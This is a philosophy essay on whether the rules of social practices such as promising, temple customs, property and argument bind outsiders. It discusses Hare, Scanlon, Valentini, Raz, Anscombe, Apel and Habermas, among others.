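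Gilbert's theory explains the authority of a practice over its participants better than Searle's does. In Lyra's treehouse, members who have openly agreed to wear hats may owe it to each other to wear them, even if they no longer feel like it. The adult who leans in to announce dinner has made no such agreement. Gilbert treats a social rule as a requirement on the members of the group that accepts it, so her theory offers no way to extend the norm to people outside the group.

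### The insincere promiser

Suppose Jones promises to collect Smith from the airport at midnight, and Smith turns down another lift. Jones stays at home. The next day he says that he has never accepted the institution of promising and used the words only as a detached speaker would.

Hare describes two people who resemble Jones. One is an opponent of fox hunting who turns up at the meet, runs after the hounds and talks like a hunter, but helps the fox escape whenever he safely can. The other is a Machiavellian politician who makes promises without believing that anyone has a duty to keep them. Such people depend on others who accept the rules, since nobody could make a false promise if nobody believed in promises. But Hare insists they do not contradict themselves. The politician can say he was only pretending to think that promises ought to be kept, just as a liar pretends to believe what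 he says.

Jones may therefore be consistent, but it does not follow that he stood outside the practice when he spoke. Searle's conditions exclude actors and jokers, whose audience can usually tell that they are not promising, but Jones gave no such sign. As Hindriks notes, people don't let someone off a promise because he says he never intended to keep it. They could hardly do otherwise, since Smith can't inspect Jones's private attitudes, and no promise would be worth having if a silent reservation could cancel it. Similarly, in contract cases, English courts generally consider what a person's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe.

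A private reservation can cancel an obligation when both sides share it. Pigden mentions a couple who vow to forsake all others at a traditional wedding, with a private understanding that the marriage will be open. Their shared understanding cancels the obligation that the vow would usually create. It would still hold if only the husband had this in mind.

So the norm applies to Jones, but whether he has an authoritative reason to respect it is a separate question. Here Smith has a stronger argument than the rules of promising. Jones deliberately got Smith to rely on him, knew that Smith would be stranded, and let it happen. Smith can object to this without mentioning the institution of promising, and Jones's opinion of that institution is no defence.

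A small change to the story separates the two grounds for criticism. Suppose a friend had warned Smith that Jones's promises are worthless, and Smith had kept the other lift. By the standards of promising, Jones has still broken a promise. But nobody relied on him and nobody was stranded, so Smith's complaint is much weaker, though he can still object that Jones tried to deceive him. If Jones had instead said, "I don't accept promising, so don't count on me", he would not have made a promise.

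### Midgley on games and promises

In *The Game Game*, Midgley (1974) rejects the idea, suggested by Hare's title, that people could stop promising as easily as they stop playing bridge. She reads Hare a little unfairly as saying that the duty to keep promises would vanish if people decided not to play, but her main argument doesn't depend on that reading.

Philosophers treat games as closed systems, which people can drop without disturbing anything else. Midgley doubts that this is true even of games, since people in Glasgow would object if someone there gave up football. She thinks it is certainly false of promising. A person who agrees to play cricket has usually promised, in effect, not to fall asleep in the outfield or storm off when bowled. Without promising, there might be no games, marriage or property. She concludes that promising is "a condition of having institutions" rather than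 one institution among others.

Midgley also complains that philosophers imagine societies without promises but never fill in the details. Hare says that if nobody thought promises ought to be kept, the word would be an empty noise except when anthropologists used it. She asks who would be paying the anthropologists, and what ship they would have travelled on. Hare's inventive tribesman already has an abstract word for obligation, and she finds it hard to see how a people could have developed one without anything like a promise. Wolves can hunt together without speaking, but once humans could say "I'll drive the antelope into the valley" and "I'll wait under this tree", it must have mattered if the second speaker went off to sleep instead.

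Midgley's closest thing to a counterexample is the people of Dobu, an island off New Guinea. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict reported that they treated treachery as a virtue. Yet their treachery depended on a show of friendship that others still largely believed. One man admitted that he could not cheat for too long, or nobody would trust him in an exchange again.

Midgley makes a convincing case that a society could not give up promising and carry on much as before. Her argument is less effective against an individual who breaks promises. A society that needs most people to keep most promises can survive a few who don't. The Dobuan cheat stopped only because he expected to be caught, so a person who is sure of getting away with it doesn't have that reason to stop.

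The need for *some* way of making commitments also doesn't establish any particular set of rules. One society might let people out of a promise made in anger, while another holds them to it. To derive a specific norm from the nature of promising, a philosopher would have to show that every workable form of the practice must include it. Midgley does show that the reasons for keeping promises are more fundamental than the reasons for obeying the rules of a game, because they come from the need to cooperate, which people would have even if they had never heard the word "promise".

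### Two strangers and a river

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon went further in *Promises and Practices* (1990), arguing that the duty to keep a promise does not depend on a social practice. He imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river who share no conventions. The first man's spear has landed on the far bank, and the second man's boomerang has landed near the first man. The first man uses gestures to make the second understand that he will return the boomerang if the second throws back the spear. The second man does so, and the first picks up his spear and leaves without returning the boomerang.

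He seems to have wronged the other man much as someone who breaks a promise does, although neither of them belongs to a practice of promising. Scanlon explains the wrong by a moral principle about assurance. In Hindriks's simplified version, someone who has assured another person that she will do something must do it, unless she has a special justification or the other person consents to her not doing it. The full principle adds the conditions that she knows the other person wants the assurance and that both of them understand what she is doing.

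On this view, the words "I promise" are only a convenient way of giving assurance. The practice helps people make their intentions clear, but the duty comes from the other person's interest in relying on what they have been told. Jones's claim to have spoken from outside the practice would then be irrelevant, since he assured Smith that he would be at the airport.

Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace replied in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003) that the practice still matters. They question how the man with the spear could have given any assurance. Once he has his spear back, he gains nothing by returning the boomerang, so the other man needs some reason to believe that he will return it. That reason can't be that he will then have a duty to return it. This would be circular, because under Scanlon's principle the duty arises only after the other man has been assured.

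Scanlon tried to avoid this circle by appealing to other duties, such as the duty not to manipulate people. Kolodny and Wallace argue that these are not enough. A duty not to mislead the other man about one's present intentions, for example, gives him little protection if one later changes one's mind. An existing practice can break the circle. If people in a community generally accept that anyone who says "I promise" must perform, and generally act on it, the hearer has a reason to expect performance that does not depend on Scanlon's principle. The speaker can then give a real assurance, and the principle applies. Someone who breaks a promise violates a useful practice and also wrongs the person who trusted them.

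The circle is a real problem when two people have no other ground for trust, but often they do. The man with the spear may have an honest face, or may want to hunt with the other man tomorrow. If that reassures the other man, Scanlon's principle can apply without any convention. Kolodny and Wallace are more convincing about why promising works so widely between people who know nothing about each other.

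Hindriks points out that if the duty depends on a principle like Scanlon's, much of his own reconstruction survives. Collective acceptance can explain why certain words count as giving assurance, and the moral principle then explains why the person who gave it must do as they said. But the argument then needs a moral premise, so it no longer derives an "ought" from facts alone. The principle applies to some people outside the practice of promising, including the man who walked off with his spear, but not to a traveller who passes the same river without a word to anyone. If that traveller has a duty to throw back a stranger's boomerang, it must have some other source.

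## How a practice can give outsiders reasons

Abel is visiting a Hindu temple where everyone must take off their shoes. He isn't a Hindu, and the reasons people give for the rule don't persuade him, but he feels that he ought to take his shoes off anyway. Klosko uses this example to illustrate a theory by the political philosopher Laura Valentini, who thinks Abel is right.

The rule applies to Abel because it covers everyone who enters. But "you must remove your shoes" in a guidebook may be only a detached statement, and the rule's existence doesn't by itself give him an authoritative reason to comply. A bridge principle from outside the religion might give him such a reason to do what the religion requires of its visitors.

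One candidate is the principle that people shouldn't upset others without good reason. If the sight of Abel's shoes would upset the worshippers, he should take them off. But then the rule against shoes matters only because breaking it would upset someone. To see whether the rule ever matters in its own right, suppose Abel arrives at dawn, when the temple is empty. His shoes are new and clean, and nobody will ever know whether he wore them. Many people in his place would still hesitate to keep them on.

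### Consent

Perhaps Abel agreed to the rule by walking in. That would require that he knew about the rule, entered freely and could have stayed away without undue hardship. Consent explains the dawn visit well, since a person can break an agreement when nobody is looking, but it binds only those who consent.

John Locke tried to extend the reach of consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he claimed that anyone who merely travels on a country's highways tacitly consents to its laws. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) with the case of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man doesn't freely consent to the captain's authority by staying, because he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Most people can't leave the country where they were born as easily as Abel can wait outside the temple.

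Consent also depends on whether the person setting the terms has the right to set them. Suppose a man puts up a sign on a public street saying that anyone who walks past agrees to salute him. A pedestrian who reads the sign and keeps walking hasn't agreed to anything. The temple's sign is different because the temple has the right to turn visitors away, so explaining Abel's duty by consent already assumes a rule about who controls the building.

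Not every duty can come from consent, either. Valentini holds that the offside rule binds footballers because they implicitly agree to play by the rules. Nieswandt (2024) replies in *Must I Honor Your Convictions?* that this account works only for games. It could not explain the duty to keep promises, because that duty would then have to rest on an implicit promise to keep one's promises.

### Fair play

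In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), Hart argued that when people limit their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit, even if the beneficiaries never agreed to the rules. In *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964), Rawls added that the scheme must be just and that the person must have accepted its benefits. This principle can apply to outsiders, such as a tourist who rides a city's trams without a ticket. He takes advantage of the passengers who pay, even if he never agreed to pay himself.

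In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the counterexample of a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each of its 365 adults gets one day a year to play records, read the news and tell amusing stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening. Nozick thinks you still need not give up your day to entertain the others when your turn comes. Otherwise, people could put you under obligations by giving you things you hadn't asked for.

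A. John Simmons answered in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that the listener received benefits but did not accept them. Some benefits are easy to avoid, such as water that people have to fetch from a well. Others, such as police patrols, reach people whatever they do. People accept a benefit of the second kind only if they take it willingly, know that it comes from other people's cooperation, and think it worth what they must contribute in return. In one of Simmons's examples, a man opposes the digging of a public well and refuses to contribute, but later sneaks out at night to take some water. He owes his share even though he never consented and nobody will miss the water.

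With this limit, the principle survives Nozick's example but applies much less widely. Simmons doubted that most citizens accept the state's benefits in the required sense. Klosko has defended a wider version, which covers benefits, such as national defence, that are so necessary we can presume everyone wants them. Neither version gives the shoe rule much support. If Abel came for the quiet, fairness may require him to keep quiet too. But he has no particular interest in walking on a floor that shoes have never touched, and not everyone needs such a floor.

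### Raz on authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the first's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Acting correctly on the matter must also be more important than deciding for oneself. When these conditions hold, the directive replaces the second person's own weighing of the reasons it was meant to reflect.

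Suppose Abel already has a reason to show his hosts respect, but doesn't know what they consider respectful. If he guesses, he may take off his hat, as he would in a church, when his hosts expect him to cover his head. He will do better by following the instructions at the door. Because the principle depends on what a person knows, it can give a stranger more reason to follow a rule than an expert has. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety.

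Stephen Darwall objected that good guidance isn't enough to give someone authority. You might save for retirement much more successfully by doing exactly what a financial expert tells you. If you ignore her, you are being imprudent, but you haven't disobeyed anyone with a right to command you. This is a good objection to Raz's account of authority, but it matters less here, because Abel could have a reason to follow the temple's instructions even if nobody has a right to command him.

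A more serious limit is that the principle only passes on reasons people already have. Abel can use it to work out how to be respectful if he has a reason to be, but the temple's expertise about respect doesn't give him that reason.

### Respect for other people's commitments

Valentini's principle is meant to supply the missing reason. She defended it in her book *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023) and summarizes it in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?* (2024). According to the principle, people have an obligation to respect others' commitments if those commitments are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them is not too burdensome. Other considerations can override the obligation. A commitment is a robust intention, one that a person doesn't drop as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

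The principle extends to social norms because of what Valentini thinks norms are. A norm exists when enough people in a place publicly believe in a requirement and are committed to its being a general standard of behaviour. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, had earlier set out the argument in this way:

1. People have an overridable obligation to respect others' genuine and permissible commitments.
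2. Anyone who breaks a community's norm fails to respect the commitments of those who support it.
3. So people have an overridable obligation to respect a community's norms, if the supporters' commitments are genuine and permissible.

The obligation depends on other people's commitments, so it can apply to someone who doesn't share them. If Abel takes off his shoes only out of respect for the worshippers, Valentini doesn't count him as a supporter of the norm, but she thinks he does what he ought to do. The same reasoning applies to the dawn visit, because the worshippers remain committed after they go home.

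Valentini argues that more familiar principles, such as a duty not to disappoint people's expectations, can't do this. The norm of tipping, for example, applies even to a customer whose waiter knows she never tips. He expects nothing from her, so that duty can't explain why she should tip.

Valentini's conditions exclude many norms. A slave may robustly intend to satisfy his master's every wish, but this intention probably results from coercion, not authentic commitment. Norms that segregate a lower caste are impermissible, however sincerely people hold them. Valentini also denies that respect for Catholics requires others to follow Catholic rules. Most of those rules cover only Catholics, and a norm that required everyone to practise Catholicism would violate freedom of conscience.

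### Nieswandt's and Adams's objections

Nieswandt doubts that other people's convictions create duties. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning dressed only in the national flag, and who has put leaflets in everyone's mailbox asking them to stand to attention. The neighbour's conviction is authentic, and standing still for a moment takes almost no effort. But Nieswandt thinks she has not even a weak duty to do it. She suspects that if she had any reason to, it would be the neighbour's happiness. She also asks why it should matter to Valentini whether a conviction belongs to a social convention.

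In her earlier paper, Valentini writes that a guest should take off their shoes in the home of someone who wants clean floors, and that this requires no convention. But then she has to explain why the neighbour's wish for a salute is different. She could say that it is impermissible to demand a salute from strangers, as it is to demand that they become Catholics. Yet a brief pause on the pavement is a smaller imposition than queuing for a bus, which she thinks people ought to do where the locals are committed to it. The more likely difference is that a queue gives people a fair turn, which they have reason to want. If so, the queue's value explains part of the reason to queue that Valentini attributes to the locals' commitment.

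Nieswandt also complains that the conditions are too vague to guide anyone. Standing up for a national anthem takes little effort, but a pacifist who regards the anthem as a celebration of war may find it a great sacrifice. Valentini says that respect for others doesn't require people to give up their agency altogether, but that doesn't settle this case. Nieswandt thinks that readers decide such cases by their own moral views and then describe the result in Valentini's terms. This seems right about the hard cases, though almost no one would say that taking off his shoes is too much to ask of Abel.

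Adams (2024), in *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms*, objects that Valentini turns every social "ought" into a moral one. When Adams, an American, lived in Germany, he kept crossing the road against the lights although bystanders disapproved. He thinks their disapproval was warranted because he had broken a social norm, and that he may have been impolite, but he denies that he morally wronged them. Similarly, he says, someone who jumps a queue in England may be just a jerk.

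Adams also thinks Valentini's theory implies an absurd number of wrongs. Suppose he steals a pen from his colleague Sam in a reasonably just country. On his reading, her account of law implies that he wrongs Sam, every fellow citizen who supports the law, and every supporter of international law, which adds up to millions or even billions of wrongs.

Valentini answered both critics later in 2024, in a response on the plausibility of her principle and whether the force of social norms is primarily moral. She had already partly answered Adams in her earlier paper, where she argued that a norm's content determines whose rights a breach violates. A queue-jumper wrongs the people in the queue, not everyone in Britain who believes in queuing, and someone who stays seated during grace at an Oxford college dinner acts wrongly without violating anybody's rights. This argument deals with the queue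 case but less clearly with the pen case, because Adams derives the additional rights there from Valentini's discussion of law and sovereignty in her book.

Adams argues persuasively that "rude" is often a better word than "wrong". But he also says that a norm can bind us from one perspective and leave us free to ignore it from another. If keeping his shoes on would be merely rude, not wrong, Abel can still ask whether he has a reason not to be rude.

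A small change to the temple case raises a further problem. Suppose the worshippers are just as committed to a norm that people should go barefoot on the public road outside. On a warm day, this would be only a minor inconvenience for Abel. Yet he seems to have much less reason to take off his shoes there than in the temple, which, unlike the road, belongs to the worshippers.

### Property and people who never accepted it

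Valentini's best example is about property. A camper goes out for the day and leaves a grill and some pans outside the tent. The Rossi family, camping nearby, use them for a barbecue and leave everything exactly as they found it. Valentini thinks this was wrong, though not gravely. The Rossis caused no harm, and a community could just as well have allowed harmless borrowing, so she concludes that it was wrong because of the community's actual rule.

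It would make little difference if the Rossis were communists who rejected private property. Property differs from chess here because an owner's right consists largely of demands on other people. Nieswandt imagines coming from a culture without private property and asking what it means to own a bicycle. The explanation she receives is a list of other people's duties, such as not riding it without permission and not damaging it. If only those who accepted the rules had to follow them, a thief could avoid the duty not to steal by rejecting private property.

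The owners' commitment to the rules can't justify such demands by itself. When British settlers took land in Australia, their law treated it as if it had belonged to nobody, and Aboriginal people became trespassers in places where their families had lived for thousands of years. The High Court of Australia rejected that doctrine only in 1992. Many settlers were no doubt sincerely committed to their rules of property, but this gave Aboriginal people no reason to leave.

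Valentini can say that the settlers' commitment was impermissible, but to explain why, she needs a view about how people may acquire land and what they owe to those already there. Anyone justifying property to an outsider has to address his position, for example by showing that the rules protect his belongings too and leave him somewhere to live and a way to support himself. The Rossis could accept such a justification for a rule about grills, but the Aboriginal families could not accept one for a rule that took away their land.

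The details of a justified rule can still vary. A walker in Sweden may generally cross a stranger's field if she stays away from the house and doesn't damage the crops. In much of England, she needs permission unless there is a public path. Both arrangements seem defensible, and a visitor to either country has good reason to follow the local one.

### Anscombe on rules, rights and promises

Some philosophers think that practices can give people reasons without a further moral principle. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe is an important source for this view. *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity* (Nieswandt 2016) reconstructs it from several of her papers.

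Anscombe compares two remarks of similar form. In "You can't move that; the shelf will fall down", the second half explains the first by stating an independent fact. In "You can't sit there; it's N's place", the reason depends on the prohibition, because part of what makes it N's place is that other people can't sit there. Promises are circular in the same way. If we ask what offence someone commits by breaking a promise, the answer is that the offence consists in breaking a promise. Anscombe credits Hume with discovering this circle.

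Anscombe doesn't try to break out of it. People learn as children to respond to certain words in certain ways, as they might learn a game in which one player says "ping" and the other has to say "pong". The "have to" makes sense within the practice, and nothing more basic explains it. But a whole practice has an independent justification if people need it to achieve some important human good. She thinks that people need promising, for instance, because they must often get others to do things and usually lack the power or affection to manage it otherwise.

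On Nieswandt's reading, why a passenger has a right to a seat and what good the practice does are different questions. The passenger has the right because she bought the ticket, not because her sitting there does any good. Nieswandt suggests that the good of the practice is a background condition for the duty, not its justification. Similarly, a match won't light without oxygen, but we say it lit because someone struck it.

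This describes well how people reason about seats and promises. But the background condition matters, because it explains why property can create duties and duelling perhaps can't. The condition is that practices create duties only if they serve a human good. Even if nobody needs to mention it when asking for a seat, it looks much like a bridge principle, because it isn't a rule of property or of promising.

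It is also unclear whether the theory covers strangers. In Nieswandt's formulation, a person has a duty of this kind only if the practice exists in that person's community, and Abel's community has no rule about shoes. He might count as a member of the temple's community while he is inside, but the theory would then need to explain why entering is enough to make him one. Abel and the temple's community share the same human nature, but this shows at most that people need some ways of honouring what they hold sacred, not that Abel must follow this one.

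### Standards in force and reverence for practices

Woods (2018), in *The Authority of Formality*, defends etiquette against philosophers who regard it as merely an arbitrary standard. He imagines "schmetiquette", which covers the same situations as etiquette but gives slightly different verdicts. People mind being rude, but not being bad at schmetiquette. Woods says that etiquette is "in force" for us because we treat it as a guide to what to do, and that this gives us a reason to respect it. He calls such standards formally normative, using the term more narrowly than usual. The reasons they provide are real and affect what a person ought to do all things considered, though they may be weak.

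The words "for us" limit the theory's reach. To Abel, the temple's rules may be like schmetiquette, a standard he has never used as a guide. But he probably already tries to respect the customs of places he visits. In that case he has a reason of the kind Woods describes, but it comes from a standard he brought with him. A traveller with no such habit would need some other reason, such as wanting to avoid a scene.

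*Everywhere Chimerical* (Dannenberg 2021) follows Hume in tracing obligation to feeling. On this view, a good person keeps promises and tells the truth out of reverence for practices that are crucial to social life. A good person doesn't think the rules of these practices have unconditional authority over her, just as a loyal friend doesn't think friendship has such authority.

Christine Korsgaard had objected that such a person would sometimes be worshipping rules. In her example, a lawyer finds a dead client's latest will, which leaves the money to a worthless nephew instead of medical research. The lawyer could easily suppress it. If she values the rules about wills because they benefit society, why should she follow them when doing so plainly won't benefit society? Dannenberg admits that reverence for a rule can conflict with the values that make the rule worth revering. He thinks Hume's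 view has the merit of making sense of this conflict, and that people who "worship" certain rules in this way are admirable.

He may be right, but reverence can't move a person who doesn't feel it. Dannenberg is describing a motive that people should cultivate, not trying to prove that an indifferent stranger has an obligation. Abel may feel some reverence for hospitality, or for religious devotion in general. A visitor who feels none might be missing something important, but showing that he has a reason to take off his shoes requires more than appealing to a feeling he lacks.

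David Owens also thinks that conventions can matter in themselves, because it is good for people to be bound to each other in certain ways. *When in Rome…* (Testini 2025) quotes Owens as saying that his daughter usually needs it to be "a point of loyalty between us" that he helps her. This fits families better than tourists like Abel, who may never meet the worshippers. Testini also points out that codes of honour can require violence while binding people together and giving their lives meaning.

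### Dorsey on doing what's done

Dale Dorsey goes furthest in extending a practice's reasons to outsiders. In *Doing What's Done* (Blog of the APA, 2025), he rejects Foot's claim that a person may have no reason to do "what's done". He thinks we have such a reason simply because it *is* what's done in the social context we are in. Abel is in the temple, so he has a reason to follow its conventions even if he doesn't belong to the community, revere the practice or already use its rules as a guide.

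Dorsey disagrees with philosophers who explain such reasons by morality, including Valentini and Sarah Buss, who thinks that good manners acknowledge other people's dignity. He points out that a foreign guest who passes a dish the wrong way doesn't undermine the hosts' sense of their own worth. He also describes a man who cheers mid-piece at a concert by the jazz saxophonist Sonny Rollins, which is good behavior there. If the man does the same while the classical pianist Glenn Gould is playing, the ushers will show him out. The man admires both musicians equally, so Dorsey thinks the best explanation is that cheering is polite at the first concert and rude at the second.

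A more ordinary explanation is that the audience came to hear Gould play and the man is drowning him out. This doesn't explain every rule of manners, and Dorsey is probably right that many of them have little to do with dignity. But his view has trouble with vicious conventions. Suppose Abel visits a town where nobody will share a meal with people of a certain caste. Dorsey could say that Abel has a slight reason to refuse to eat with them, which morality easily outweighs, but it is hard to see what would be lost if Abel sat down with them. If Dorsey says instead that such conventions give no reason at all, he needs a condition that excludes them, and it will probably resemble Valentini's requirement that a norm be morally permissible.

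### Universal principles and local rules

The bridge principles have a common form:

Anyone who stands in a certain relation to a practice has a reason to do what that practice requires of them.

In consent theories, R means that x has agreed to P's rules. In fair play theories, it means that P is a just scheme whose benefits x has accepted. For Valentini, it means that the rules express other people's authentic and permissible commitments, which x can respect without an unreasonable burden.

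The principle applies to everyone, but the conclusion about A does not. Valentini mentions that Germans tip about five to ten per cent for service and that tipping is not a norm in Japan. If her principle is true, it applies to a diner in both Berlin and Tokyo, but he ought to tip only in Berlin. The German custom therefore doesn't show that everyone ought to tip. A practice's rule would hold for everyone only if everyone stood in relation R to that practice. Few people stand in that relation to the practice at Abel's temple, because few ever visit it.

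The principle has to come from somewhere other than the practice, since a temple rule about obeying temple rules would raise the same question of whether it binds outsiders. The conditions in these principles also presuppose ethical claims. Rawls requires a just scheme, Valentini requires permissible commitments, and consent binds nobody unless people ought to keep their agreements. Even Raz's principle, which needn't concern morality, works only for people who already have reasons that the directives help them follow.

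A bridge principle of this sort therefore does little to help a philosopher derive a universal ethics from a practice. Anyone who accepts Valentini's principle already holds a universal ethical claim before considering any temple. The rules about shoes give someone who rejects the principle no reason to change their mind, because they determine how Abel can show the worshippers respect but don't establish that he owes it to them.

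## From the norms of argument to universal ethics

Someone who rejects Valentini's principle can ask why he should respect other people's commitments at all. If he is prepared to weigh the answer, he has started to argue, and arguing has its own norms. The German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas tried to derive a universal ethics from those norms. Their theory, discourse ethics, starts from a practice that anyone, including a sceptic, joins by asking for a justification.

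"Discourse" here means speech in which people try to settle a disputed claim only by giving reasons. A sales pitch doesn't count, even if it contains good arguments, because the seller would be just as happy if the customer bought on impulse.

### Performative contradiction

A performative contradiction is a conflict between what a person asserts and what they must take for granted to assert it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* gives the example "It is raining but I don't believe it". Both halves of the sentence can be true at once, so Jones's wife can say, "It is raining, but Jones doesn't believe it", without contradiction. The conflict arises when Jones says it about himself, because by asserting that it is raining he presents himself as believing it.

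In *Argumentative Discourse*, Kettner (2017) applies the idea to norms. Suppose a woman argues that people may assert whatever serves their interests. If she is right, her hearers have no reason to think she is trying to tell them something true. But she needs them to assume that assertions aim at truth.

The test shows what a speaker relies on, but it doesn't show that the statement is false. Jones's sentence may be true even though he can't sensibly assert it. Similarly, there may be no duty of honesty even if nobody can argue against one without relying on honesty.

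Kettner answers that the validity of a claim is only what people who exchange reasons could construct together, so if nobody can dispute a norm without accepting it, there is no further question about its validity. But this theory of validity is contested. A sceptic who thinks that a moral norm would need some other basis, and that it has none, can argue without accepting the theory.

### Apel's ultimate justification

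Apel gave a compact version of his argument in an essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr included in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (1990). It has roughly four steps:

1. Anyone who argues seriously claims that what they say is valid, and not only for the people in the room.
2. To make such a claim is to submit it to everyone who could assess it, and so to accept all possible arguers as having equal rights in the discussion.
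3. Anyone who argues against this norm relies on it, and so commits a performative contradiction.
4. Therefore nobody can reject the norm by argument, and it needs no further foundation.

Kettner offers a useful defence of the second step. If arguers could take some people's reasons less seriously than their own from the start, they could end any disagreement by discounting whoever raised it, without finding out whose reasons were better.

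The fourth step is Apel's reply to an old difficulty about foundations. If every principle needs a proof, the proofs go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at a principle that someone refuses to defend. Apel agrees that any proof of his norm would be circular, since whoever offered it would already be arguing, but he takes this circularity as a sign that the norm is unavoidable. He says the difficulty arises only if justifying something always means deriving it from something else.

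Apel wanted the norms of argument to govern more than conduct in debate. He contrasts arguing with bargaining, and points out that rival parties in a mafia can also reach an agreement. They might let the drugs trade run undisturbed because that suits them all, at the expense of people who had no say. Apel holds that an argument about a norm must consider the interests of everyone the norm affects, which rules out such deals.

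That conclusion goes beyond the four steps. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, another paper by Kettner, reports that Apel's basic principle requires the community of arguers to concern itself with all human needs that argument can reconcile with the needs of others. To reach this principle, Apel also assumed that nobody should sacrifice a human interest unnecessarily. This is a decent assumption, but people can argue without making it. A mathematician might treat a junior colleague as an equal in checking a proof, and accept her corrections, without caring whether she can pay her rent.

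### Habermas's principle of universalisation

Habermas thought that performative contradictions help identify the rules of argument but do not justify them. He borrowed a sample of these rules from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Under these rules, everyone who can speak and act may take part in a discourse. They may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and no one may use coercion to stop them.

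In 1983 he proposed to derive a moral principle from these rules:

1. Anyone who argues presupposes the rules of discourse.
2. Anyone who argues about a norm has some idea of what justifying a norm involves.
3. Therefore anyone who argues about a norm implicitly accepts the principle of universalisation.

Under this principle, known as (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the effects that general compliance would foreseeably have on everyone's interests, and prefers them to the effects of the known alternatives. Habermas then inferred a second principle, (D), that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could approve it as participants in a practical discourse. Unlike Kant's test, which each person can apply alone, (U) is meant to describe something people do together.

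The derivation has a gap. Suppose a village is debating whether to build a dam that would flood one farm. Everyone speaks, including the farmer, and nobody threatens anyone. One woman argues that the right rule is to build whatever produces the most food in total, and that the dam is therefore justified even though the farmer can't accept losing his land. She has listened to him, answered his questions and let him state his needs. She has broken none of Alexy's rules, yet she rejects (U).

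Habermas can exclude her only by strengthening the second premise. If justifying a norm *means* showing that everyone affected can accept its consequences, she has misunderstood what she is doing. But then the premise already contains most of (U), and she can reply that this is not what she means by justification.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics think the derivation works, and neither do his followers, with the possible exception of William Rehg. Finlayson, in *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics*, argues that (U) cannot be formally derived from non-moral principles. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more hopeful, but suggests that a successful deduction would probably need (D) as a premise, along with accounts of what unconditional norms mean and how argument works. A sceptic could reasonably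 reject (D), which already ties the validity of a norm to the agreement of everyone it affects.

Habermas moved in this direction in the 1990s, when he started from a more general version of (D) and presented (U) as a hypothesis rather than a proven conclusion. The political philosopher Seyla Benhabib preferred to drop (U) and support (D) with openly moral premises of universal respect and equal reciprocity. She is more candid, and her version is probably better as ethics. But it no longer derives a moral conclusion from the mere fact that a person argues, and the woman in the village could say that she respects the farmer by counting his losses equally with everyone else's gains.

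### Rules that end with the argument

Even if Apel's four steps show that people who are arguing ought to treat each other as equals, a universal ethics would need the same norm to hold for people who are not arguing. Habermas raised this problem against Apel in 1983, in a passage that Paolicchi (2015) quotes at length in *Escepticismo y mundo de la vida*. Habermas wrote that rules people cannot avoid within discourse do not obviously govern what they do outside it, so applying them to conduct would take a separate justification. Even if arguers have to treat each other as responsible and equal partners, they could drop this requirement as soon as they stopped arguing. He gave the example of a state's guarantee of free expression, which he thought nobody could justify simply by pointing to the rules of discourse.

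A minister might debate censorship with a newspaper editor, listening carefully, answering every objection and withdrawing a claim that turns out to be false. The next morning he might sign an order closing her newspaper. That may be seriously wrong, but it is not a performative contradiction, because signing an order does not assert anything. He also need not have contradicted himself during the debate. He needed the editor to be free to answer him that evening, but he could consistently argue that newspapers should not print such answers.

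Apel replied that argument differs from other activities because it is the only one in which people can settle disputed claims to validity, whatever activity the claims come from. He thinks anyone who asks whether an ethics is binding has already chosen to settle the matter by reasons instead of force or bargaining. In a later passage that Paolicchi quotes, Apel added that serious arguers have always accepted that the principle they follow in discourse should also govern conflicts of interest in the rest of life.

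The first part of the reply is plausible, but it doesn't take the argument far enough. A court's judgments about driving apply on the road, but the rules of the courtroom, such as standing for the judge, do not. Similarly, people who argue well might conclude that everyone ought to be honest, including people who have never argued about it. But they would need reasons for that conclusion, and the rules of their discussion do not supply them.

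If Apel's claim about what arguers have always accepted were true, the norms of argument would bind them outside argument too. The minister seems to be a counterexample, because he can argue about censorship in good faith and still deny that he owes his opponents the same openness in government. If Apel answers that the minister wasn't really serious, then "serious" means willing to live by the rules of argument, and fewer people argue seriously than one might have thought.

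Apel also accepts that people can't simply carry the rules of argument into practical life. In the essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr published, he discusses politicians negotiating disarmament. Each may sincerely accept discourse ethics, but neither can be sure that the other does, and each is responsible for a population. A negotiator who disclosed everything she knew, as she might in an open inquiry, could endanger her country. Apel concludes that such people must sometimes act strategically while working towards conditions that would make this unnecessary. This is sensible advice, but it draws on a politician's responsibility for other people's safety, which is not a rule of argument.

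Paolicchi thinks that Habermas confuses the validity of a norm with people's willingness to follow it. Someone who breaks the rules of discourse has not refuted them, since he would have to argue to do that. Paolicchi is right about this, but Habermas's objection is about whether those rules apply outside discourse. A library's rule of silence is still valid when visitors break it, but it doesn't apply in the street.

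Paolicchi sees that this leaves a problem and proposes that philosophers look for the norms of argument already present in other conduct, even in acts such as opening a window or taking a taxi, instead of transferring the norms to it. On this view, a person who acts meaningfully already presupposes a community that could understand the act and makes claims that others could challenge, and so would be subject to the norms of discourse even without speaking.

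The proposal would solve the scope problem if it worked, but Paolicchi leaves the detailed reconstruction for another occasion. The difficulty is that a person's act can make sense to others without the person claiming that it is justified. If a burglar opens a window to steal the silver, his neighbours would understand what he was doing and why, but he need not think that they could accept it.

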